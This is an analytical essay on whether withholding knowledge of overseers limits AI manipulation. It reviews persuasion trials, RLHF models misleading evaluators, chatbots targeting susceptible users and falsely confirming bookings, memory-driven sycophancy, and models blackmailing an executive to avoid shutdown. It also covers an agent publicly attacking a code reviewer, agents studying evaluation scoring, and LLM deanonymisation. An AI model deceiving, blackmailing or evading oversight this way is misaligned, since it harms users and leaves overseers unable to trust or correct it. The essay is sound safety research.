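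Google DeepMind ran the longest of the trials. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and a third's had only the current conversation. At the end, participants did a task in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers.

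This task resembles an overseer's job more than a political debate does, because people had to reject bad output from an AI that had information about them. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more impossible suggestions than the group whose chatbot kept no information. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted about half a suggestion more of the plausible kind, but this analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of tests. The chatbots also weren't trying to get bad ideas accepted, so the trial is weak evidence about a system that uses what it knows about people to do that.

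Akbulut and colleagues also found that after one session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the third group. Some may have been unsettled by a chatbot that seemed to know them, but the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The way the chatbots behaved when told to personalise may also have put people off. The survey group's willingness to take advice then rose faster than the third group's, so a ten-minute trial would have measured only the initial resistance.

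### From strangers to overseers

The trials probably understate how much a system gains from information about the person it is persuading, because they measured only what a profile adds to the information the untailored AI already had. In the investment trial, the untailored AI had each person's first ranking and the reasons for it. In the debates, GPT-4 could read what its opponent wrote, and language models can infer some personal attributes from text. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points more. Some of that gain may come from answering the person's objections, though a conversation also has room for more facts.

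The profiles also left out the information that seems to matter most. *Beyond Demographics* suggests that people's past ratings predict their judgement much better than their demographics do, but the persuasion trials mostly gave the AI demographics, values, hobbies or opinions on the question being argued. None gave it a long record of how the recipient had judged similar arguments before. DeepMind's trial came closest, with a memory of at most four earlier conversations. A system could build up such a record if its work went to the same three officials for years, or to the same AI grader thousands of times.

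The figures can still give a rough sense of scale. In the example with several reviewers, exploiting general weaknesses of human judgement got 40% of bad designs past any one reviewer, while knowing her blind spots got 80% past her. If a model of one reviewer adds to general knowledge in the same proportion as tailoring did in the political conversations, about 5%, the 40% becomes 42%, and the chance that an approved design is good falls only from 20% to 19%. If it adds as much as tailoring did in the investment trial, where 1.7 times as many people changed their ranking, the 40% becomes 68% and the chance falls to 13%. Neither trial supports a jump to 80%. But changing someone's opinion is different from getting a flaw past someone who is looking for it, so these numbers only illustrate a possible range.

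None of the trials involved an AI system's own overseers. The participants were strangers to the AI, most of them met it once, and the largest samples discussed politics, where people have often heard the main arguments before. Professional reviewers may differ from one another less than the public does, because they share training and written criteria. In that case, most of the harmful influence would come from general knowledge of people, and hiding information about individual reviewers would prevent little of it. AI graders may differ much more. General knowledge of people would not have revealed the keywords that swayed the grader in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, and those keywords would probably have had little effect on a human official.

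## Which knowledge AI systems used when they misled or threatened people

In the persuasion trials, researchers told an AI system to change people's minds and sometimes gave it a profile of the person. AI systems have also misled and threatened people without being asked to, mostly in experiments. Withholding detailed knowledge of their overseers would be a good defence if the systems needed it to do this, but would achieve much less if a few general facts about people were enough.

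### Misleading hurried evaluators

Training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can teach a model to give wrong answers that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with models that are now old and small. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote short programs. Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were correct, and they compared how 45 evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program, and earned more for judging correctly.

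The training made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers in one version of the question task, up from 41%, and 70% in another, up from 47%. They also accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. Random guessing would have accepted half of the wrong answers to the questions, so the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at catching them.

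The models in the question task had no information about these evaluators. They were trained using ratings from an earlier experiment and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Tricks that had pleased those raters also worked on new people. The trained models no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. They also invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, which most readers with three minutes to check will not recognize as invented.

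Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible evaluators could explain the result. After the model's training, 71% and 76% of evaluators made more mistakes on the two versions of the question task, and 90% did on the programming task. If the model had learned a trick that exploited one person's quirks, most of the other evaluators would have been unaffected.

The programming task is less clear-cut. There were too few human ratings to train on, so Wen and colleagues first studied how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The reward was therefore based on a habit of the same group that would later judge the results. The trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests and failed on harder inputs. In one pair of wrong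 programs, the trained model's program fooled people even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58% and did not fool them.

Information about the overseers did reach this model, but most programmers given ten minutes would probably check a program similarly, so replacing the evaluators with other competent people would hardly have helped. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

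In the earlier worked example, general weaknesses of human judgement doubled the share of bad designs that got past a reviewer, from 20% to 40%. In Wen's experiment, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. The same increase in the worked example would raise the 20% to between 30% and 32%, and the chance that an approved design is good would fall from 33% to about 24%. A system that knows nothing about any individual reviewer could therefore make approval considerably less reliable. Wen's models couldn't have exploited knowledge of individuals, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more damage that knowledge would have done.

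### Picking out susceptible users

Paid raters have some protection because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that this protection disappears when developers train on ratings from users. When the model answers a user, it has already read that user's messages and perhaps notes from earlier conversations.

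Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or smoking. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement of the habit. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' bad habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. One trained model told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was clever.

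At first, the chatbot's notes described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent, which strongly hinted at whom to target. Williams and colleagues then tried a version in which the users differed only in their favourite colour, with susceptible users liking red and the others liking blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the notes called people gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that a model may be more careful with users described as gullible, and so take longer to learn that encouraging them leads to high ratings. Since no theory of personality links liking red to bad judgement, the chatbot needed only a type of person and a record of how that type rated its answers.

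In another version, half of the users were susceptible, and they began with the same notes and messages as the others, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. If the same rates held among 1,000 users of whom 20 were susceptible, the chatbot would behave harmfully toward 15 of those 20, but also toward 196 of the other 980, whose low ratings would probably train it to stop. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on how common susceptible users are. The rarer they are, the more accurately a system has to identify them for targeting them to improve its ratings overall.

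This gives the first view some support. Hiding profiles would do little to protect evaluators who all fall for the same invented statistic, but it could protect an unusual person whom a system can't otherwise identify. The users here were also overseers because they served as raters.

Some of the checks also failed to detect the targeting. On standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before its training. An auditor who doesn't resemble the victims may see only the good behaviour. The independent audit in the first view assumes that a system can't shape its output to satisfy the auditor, but this chatbot could pass a test by treating the tester like most other users.

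In a different setting, a chatbot needed no information about the user to mislead them, because it exploited what any user in that position would fail to see. It tried to book a flight or a hotel with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

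All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. The experiments show that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often this happens with real users.

### Profiles, flattery and political opinions

Assistants that remember their users already hold the sort of profile that a model could exploit. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of such profiles using two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who asked an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then asked five language models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a web forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as flattering if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.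 Without information about the user, the models gave flattering answers between 30% and 73% of the time.

Adding a short profile distilled from a student's conversations raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

Flattering someone mostly requires knowing that people like to hear they were right. When students rated how well Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed their personalities, better guesses did not go with significantly more flattery. The full conversations, from which the profiles came, raised flattery by only 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Even conversations unrelated to the student raised it by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and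 Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information.

Echoing political opinions was different, because a model needed knowledge of the individual to do it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained possible government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how well each explanation matched their own views. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had a very accurate idea of a student's politics, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it had no idea.

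*Recalling Too Well* (2026) suggests that the way an assistant stores information matters too. It compares memory systems with plain chat history in simulated conversations where the user holds a misconception. The memory systems made models more likely to give in to the misconception, and the step that extracts notes from a conversation accounted for a substantial part of the increase. This is a little surprising because, in the research on digital twins, summaries of people predicted them less well than their raw answers did. If both results hold generally, notes can leave an assistant less well informed about its user and more inclined to agree with them. This may happen because a note keeps the user's opinion and drops the doubts that surrounded it.

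A single stored note about a user can be enough to make a model repeat the user's false beliefs. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs objective questions with notes that contain clearly false beliefs, and models repeat the beliefs without any pressure from the user. They also defer to users whose notes describe them as experts. An agent can create such a note itself. In the 1,600 tasks of *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), it can accept a user's claim, write it into the user's profile and rely on it in a later chat that has no access to the original conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge when to use a memory and when to ignore, limit or update it. A note that the chair believes trams always pay for themselves might be enough to distort the cost estimates of an assistant working for the transport panel.

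Deleting the profile would therefore often help, though not quite for the reason supporters of the first view give. The profile seems to encourage flattery more by reminding the system that there is someone to please than by giving it insight into the user.

### Threatening an executive with a secret

In the main experiment of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a language model needed only one personal fact to blackmail an executive. The model managed email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. From the emails, it learned that the executive, Kyle, was having an affair and was going to shut it down that afternoon. The researchers had also given it the goal of serving American interests, which the company was abandoning, but nobody had told it to threaten anyone.

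Anthropic tested 16 models 100 times each with the same instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

The model found its leverage in the company email it had been assigned to read. Kyle had angrily told his lover never to write to his work address, so he obviously wanted the affair kept secret. From general knowledge, the model could tell that most married people would be afraid of an email about an affair reaching their spouse. It didn't need to know Kyle's temperament, his past decisions or what kind of argument persuades him. In one run, a model posed as an automated security system and wrote to Kyle's wife instead of bargaining with him. In another, a model told the entire staff about the affair.

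The affair belongs at the far end of the scale from physiology to one's own overseer, because it is a private fact about the person who was about to shut the system down. But it is only a single fact, and a ban on psychological profiles of overseers would not have removed it from the inbox.

Other scenarios required even less knowledge. When a competitor asked for a military contractor's confidential blueprints, three of the models leaked them in every run, without using any private information about an executive. In a deliberately extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. DeepSeek-R1 canceled it in 94% of runs. It only had to know about Kyle's body that, like everyone, he needed to breathe.

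Private information did not lead to blackmail without a motive. No model blackmailed anyone in control runs where Anthropic removed the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals but left the sensitive personal information in place. Explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still high.

The experiment is evidence about what information is sufficient for blackmail, but its rates don't estimate how often blackmail would happen in a real office. Anthropic designed the scenarios so that blackmail looked like the only way for the model to protect its goals, and revised the prompts to make its own models more likely to misbehave. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs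 where it stated that it was being evaluated.

A milder case occurred outside the laboratory in 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python graphics library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. According to his account, which appears in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then published a personalised attack on him to shame him into accepting the code. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent had researched his background first. Shambaugh did not know who owned the agent, so it is hard to rule out that a person encouraged it. If his account is right, this case best fits the first view, because the agent looked for information about the person whose decision was blocking its code. Keeping information about Shambaugh out of its memory would not have been enough, since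 it could search for him.

### Changing the system and leaving the secret in the inbox

Anthropic later reduced blackmail in these tests by changing its models' inclinations, not what they could read. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time on average when tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Further training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

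The most efficient training material consisted of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. It worked as well as the best training on similar temptations, using about 1/28 as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

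After training on the advice conversations, one model still had access to the emails about Kyle's affair in the inbox, and had as much information about him as the models that had threatened him. Its reasoning still listed blackmail as an option and noted that the emails could destroy his marriage, but it then rejected the idea as coercion and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company.

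This result supports the sceptic who replied to the Arbital entry on the behaviorist genie. A system that would exploit its overseers if it could is already unsafe, and here correcting that tendency worked without removing the secret. But developers can't be sure that they have corrected it in every situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, which is how the models that Wen and Williams studied went wrong. Withholding secrets that a system doesn't need is therefore still a sensible second defence.

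A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. To do any of this undetected, an agent mainly has to know what its overseers are likely to check.

### The cases by kind of knowledge

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main goal of agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This is knowledge of a procedure rather than of a person. The table lists this case with the others.

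| Case | What the system used | Kind of knowledge | Would withholding information about individual overseers have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that convinced evaluators (Wen and colleagues) | Invented evidence and consistent arguments persuade hurried readers | General psychology | No |
| Wrong programs that passed evaluators' tests (Wen and colleagues) | People write a few simple tests | General psychology, learned partly from the evaluators' own habits | Hardly |
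| False booking confirmations (Williams and colleagues) | Users can't see that the tool failed | Procedure | No |
| Encouraging bad habits (Williams and colleagues) | Which users reward encouragement | Type of person, applied to one user | Partly, since conversation also gave users away |
| Flattering advice (Jain and colleagues) | People like to hear that they were right | General psychology | Often, although insight into the user was not the cause |
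| Echoing political views (Jain and colleagues) | The user's own politics | One's own overseer | Yes |
| Blackmail in a fictional company (Anthropic) | An affair mentioned in an email | Private fact about one's own overseer | Yes, but the job was to read the email |
| Public attack on a reviewer (The Decoder) | The reviewer's background | One's own overseer | Only if the agent couldn't look him up |
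| Agents investigating their evaluation (METR) | How the scoring worked | Procedure | No |

If an overseer model means a detailed picture of how a particular person thinks, these cases are evidence against the claim that the risk comes mainly from overseer models. None of the systems clearly needed such a picture. To mislead people, they mostly relied on weaknesses that nearly everyone shares or on things that nobody in the overseer's position could see.

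The claim is stronger for coercion. Blackmail and public shaming both used personal information about the individual who stood in the system's way, and it is hard to see how either could have worked without it. General knowledge of people can be enough to design a trick that fools most of them, but a threat to reveal a secret requires information about a particular person.

The number of rows of each kind means little, because researchers chose most of the scenarios and built them to produce bad behaviour. Most of the systems also had little chance to use a detailed overseer model. Wen's models never learned who would judge them, and the executive in the email experiment was new to the job. None of these studies tested a designer that had submitted networks to the same three officials for ten years, which might well discover something more effective than a general trick. They do show that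 a general trick can be enough. Keeping the officials' private email away from the designer would remove its best material for blackmail without making the network any worse, but an invented passenger forecast could still fool all three officials and whoever replaced them.

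## Whether general knowledge turns into a model of the overseer

Keeping three officials' records out of a system's training data protects them only if the system can't infer the missing information. A system that knows a lot about people in general may need only a few messages from an official to infer it. Privacy research offers a precise way to state how much removing someone's records protects them.

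### What removing a person's records guarantees

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that a computation's output hardly changes when one person's record is removed from the data. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the formal definition. A randomised computation M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

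Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In the transit case, M could be the training of the design system, which outputs the trained system. D includes one official's old verdicts, and D′ is the same data without them. S could be all the systems that hide faults in the appendix she never reads. Pr is the probability that training, with its random choices, produces one of those systems. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is, and e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, her records make no difference. If ε is 0.1, they can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, so a 20% chance could rise to 22.1%. If ε is 1, they can make it up to about 2.7 times as likely.

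For an overseer, the "record" has to contain everything the dataset holds about her. If each of her 100 verdicts counted as a separate record and ε were 0.1, removing them all could change a probability by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, because the limit applies to each record separately. That is no meaningful protection. According to *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), some applications protect something smaller than a person, such as whether a user made a trip in a given week. That might be enough for a bus passenger, but it wouldn't hide an overseer's habits, which show up across years of verdicts.

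Replacing individual records with totals can still expose individuals. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of two questions to a medical database: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. The difference between the answers reveals whether X has the trait. Statistics about a panel of three can easily reveal one member's vote in the same way.

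Even a perfect privacy guarantee, though, doesn't prevent conclusions about a person that follow from general knowledge. Dwork and Roth imagine a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes may now raise his premiums. The study has affected him, but it would have done so whether or not he took part, so they don't consider it a leak of his information. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) likewise counts something as a breach only if an observer's conclusions about a person depend on whether the study used that person's data.

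This is a sensible rule for medical research, because researchers wanted to find the link between smoking and cancer. It is much less reassuring to an overseer, who wants the system to be unable to predict which faults she will miss. It makes little difference to her whether the prediction comes from her own records or from those of a thousand similar people.

### From a type of person to one official

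Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of transport officials skip technical appendices. During a review, 60% of those who skip them ask a question that the appendix answers, compared with 15% of those who read them. The system has learned these rates from other officials. A new official then asks such a question. Someone who skips appendices is four times as likely to ask it, so the probability that she skips them rises from 20% to 50%. A second such question in another review raises it to 80%.

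In the earlier worked example, tricks that exploit general weaknesses got 40% of bad designs past a reviewer. Suppose hiding a fault in the appendix works 80% of the time on an official who skips the appendix and 20% of the time on one who reads it. For the table, suppose also that the system always uses whichever trick is more likely to work, that each question is independent evidence, and that one design in ten is good.

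| Telling questions from the official | Chance that she skips appendices | Bad designs that pass | Chance that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| One | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Two | 80% | 68% | 13% |
| Three | 94% | 76% | 12% |
| System is certain | 100% | 80% | 11% |

The system can build most of a model of this blind spot from three questions, although its training data contained nothing about the overseer. The example makes the inference easy because each question is very revealing. If each one were only 1.2 times as likely to come from someone who skips appendices as from someone who reads them, the system would need about 16 questions to reach the 80% that it reaches here after two.

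### Inferring traits from text

Language models were already good at this kind of inference in 2023. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) quotes a comment about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. As with the smoker, a general fact and one remark were enough to reveal something about a particular person.

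Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles with an average of 11 comments each. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits, including 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. People had labelled the traits by reading the same profiles, so the test left out traits that human readers couldn't find. The profiles also came from forums chosen because they were likely to contain personal details. After standard anonymising software had removed every location it could detect, GPT-4 still guessed 55% of locations correctly. In a simulation, a chatbot steered conversations towards users' location, age and sex, and guessed 59.2% of them correctly even though the simulated users tried to keep them private.

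These traits wouldn't help a system much with a transport official, whose past verdicts would be a far better guide. Learning someone's identity can be much more useful than learning their age, because it may lead to everything else they have written.

### Inferring identity from text

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent web search and summaries of 338 users' posts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The summaries contained no names or links. The agent named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had once linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous.

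The agent also needed much less text in some cases. It appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists, each from a single interview in which they told an AI about their work, though Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches themselves.

In another test, they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were correct. The method found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% among 89,000. They extrapolate that it would find about 45% among a million. The amount of text mattered more than the number of candidates. Using only people's opinions about films, the method linked 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

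An overseer's messages to an AI system are usually shorter than a forum history. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations in which the user typically wrote only 45 to 58 words in total. They matched anonymous conversations to earlier ones from known users, at a setting that wrongly matched no more than 10% of people who weren't in the earlier data. They counted a user as identified if at least one conversation was linked correctly. The method identified 50% to 75% of programmers using coding agents, but at most about 10% of people using a general chatbot. The programmers' figure is based on only about 30 people. Programmers also tend to return to the same project, which probably makes them easier to recognise than people who ask a chatbot about unrelated topics.

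### Recognising a reviewer from one review

The evidence closest to oversight comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could identify who wrote 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, saw one review at a time, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates, and named the right person for 55% of them. When given a list of 3,672 possible reviewers, it named the right person for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews.

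Peer reviewers, like officials on the transport panel, write judgements that decide whether work is accepted. But most of these reviewers had papers online for the model to learn from. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and for none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 recent posts in the same forum, but only 2% of those by users with none.

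An AI system is therefore fairly unlikely to recognize a transport official who has published nothing, but the researchers who oversee AI systems are probably among the people it is most likely to recognize. Developers who want overseers their system doesn't know could start by asking it, as Desai and colleagues did.

A model that can name a writer seems to know other things about them too, though not necessarily how they judge. Desai and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, only a username and a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then showed it each comment and asked who had written it. Among the users it had both rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the right person for 45%. It never did so for users it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. This shows that the model had stored something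 distinctive about the familiar users' writing, but nobody tested whether it could predict their verdicts.

Rewriting texts to hide their authors gave mixed results. In Desai and colleagues' tests, AI paraphrasing reduced two models' success on a smaller set of private reviews from about 41% to 15%. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting barely protected users. Their method could still use the topics people wrote about, and protecting someone required disguising all their conversations.

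Some systems don't have to infer facts about their overseers, because the information reaches them through data or contact not meant to carry it. This is called *leakage*, and *user awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes a simple case. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts the user's email address into the text the model reads. When the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher, some models become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects vary between models and between researchers, but a researcher who tests a model under her own name may see behaviour that other users don't.

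A system may also identify people without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents sometimes connected anonymous records to individuals during ordinary tasks, although they did so more often when asked.

### Christiano's case against relying on ignorance

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Paul Christiano considered keeping AI systems ignorant of people to solve a slightly different problem. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions and reward the answers that people judge to be right. The system could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to predict what a human would say, which Christiano called the "instrumental policy". The two policies give the same answers until the humans are wrong about something. Christiano worried that the instrumental policy might be easier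 to learn. He asked whether developers could make it harder to learn by telling the system little about people, or by hiding details of its training, so that the system would answer honestly instead.

One way to learn the instrumental policy is to reuse a model of people that the system already has. This would be impossible for a system with no information about people, but Christiano thought some would inevitably leak from the environment, because the things people make reveal how they think. For example, a metro map with evenly spaced stations suggests that its readers care more about the order of the stops than the distances between them. A policy of predicting people's answers can use such clues, though an honest policy may not need them. The system could end up somewhere between the two. Christiano thought moderate leakage might be fine, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

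A system could also learn to translate its own picture of the world into people's. Christiano argued that hiding information can't prevent this, because training a system to answer people's questions already gives it enough information to work out how they see the world. Similarly, however carefully developers clean the training data, each acceptance or rejection still gives the system some information about the overseer who made it.

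Christiano's broader objection was that this approach is "security through obscurity", a computer security term for protection that depends on attackers not finding out how a system works. Safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an AI that keeps getting better at working things out. The 2026 results show how quickly that can fail. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 17% of the Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, did so for 31%. A new model may therefore be able to identify an overseer who was anonymous to the previous one. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training.

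He did concede that hiding information about humans breaks the particular arguments he had given in two recent posts for why the problem is hard. He could imagine returning to the idea if other approaches failed, but he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

This concession supports a wide exclusion much more than the narrow proposal. A system that keeps its general knowledge of people can use it to predict what a typical official would say, and most of the time the actual official will probably say the same. So the narrow proposal would depend on secrecy without gaining the main benefit Christiano saw in it.

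The narrow proposal is easier to test, however. One comment on Christiano's post points out that it is hard to test whether a system has learned what humans are like, because nobody can repeat the training in a world where humans are different. But developers can train small systems with and without one official's records and compare them. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, between a dataset D and a dataset D′ that differs only in one person's records.

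Although developers can't change human nature, they can keep a system from knowing who will review its design by choosing the reviewer by lot after the system submits it. The reviewer's identity then works like a secret key. Christiano distinguished hiding a key, which protects a message even from someone who knows everything else about the method, from hiding how the method works. Even a system that knew every candidate well could exploit only the weaknesses that many of them share. This doesn't work for a chat assistant, whose user is there from the first message.

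### Whether a crude model is much less dangerous

Defenders of the narrow proposal can accept all of this and reply that a crude model of an overseer, formed over a few messages, may be much less dangerous than one built over years. If so, developers only need to prevent long acquaintance between the system and its overseers, which doesn't require perfect secrecy.

A good deal of evidence supports this. Lermen and colleagues' method was about 15 times as successful with people who shared ten or more films as with those who shared one. In chess, 20 games improved predictions of a player's moves by only about two percentage points. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found that models identified authors 43.3% of the time from samples of each author's writing, but at most 33.3% of the time from short descriptions of each author's style. A rough impression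 therefore loses useful detail, although each description was based on a single sample, and descriptions based on more text might have done better. A wrong impression can also be worse than none, as the mistargeted donation appeals showed.

The reply is weaker when the system has already learned about the overseer in training, even if no one intended it to. A few messages from a well-known researcher may be enough for the system to recognise her, and it can then use what it learned about her, even if it is forbidden to keep notes between conversations.

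A more capable system also learns more from the same amount of contact, which fits Shah's point that such a system could learn about people very quickly. When Desai and colleagues let Fable 5.2 reason for longer, its success rate rose from 8% to 38% with Reddit users it knew slightly, and from zero to about 8% with users it didn't know at all. If developers decide that 50 messages are too few to be dangerous, they will have to recheck that number for each new model.

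The kind of weakness the overseer has also matters. In the table, the system learned so quickly because it already knew that some officials skip appendices and only had to find out whether this one did. A system can know about most common weaknesses in advance, such as trusting any claim that comes with a map or tiring towards the end of a long document. Brief contact with an official may be enough to exploit these weaknesses, and keeping the official's records out of training does little to prevent it.

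A weakness that fits no known type is much harder to discover. Suppose an official approves anything that reminds him of the tram line he helped build as a young engineer. A system couldn't infer this from studying officials in general, and he might never mention it in his messages. The system would probably have to see many of his verdicts to notice the pattern. For weaknesses like this, the reply seems right, and limiting how long a system works with the same official would give real protection. The limit would protect an AI grader much less, because it can return thousands of verdicts in an afternoon.

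## Whether a model of the overseer can be withheld, detected or removed

Developers who want to keep a system from modelling its overseers can choose what it reads in training, modify the system afterwards, monitor or edit its internal state while it works, or control who reviews its output. The narrow proposal needs a method that removes the system's knowledge of three particular officials while keeping its knowledge of officials, riders and readers in general.

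### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well leaving documents out of the training data keeps a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main collection. A milder filter used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged.

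The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one version of the biology test. They also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The filter did not stop models from using information in the prompt. They answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper before each question. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of the subject, prevented this. But it also failed once someone retrained the model on the subject.

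Some of this should carry over to facts about named people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. An official's past verdicts are precise and few, and listing three names is easier than listing every term in a branch of biology. But the prompt is much more likely to contain information about an overseer than about a virus, because she writes to the system about its work. The biology test also covered facts that a model can hardly guess, whereas a system can often guess a verdict from what it knows about officials in general.

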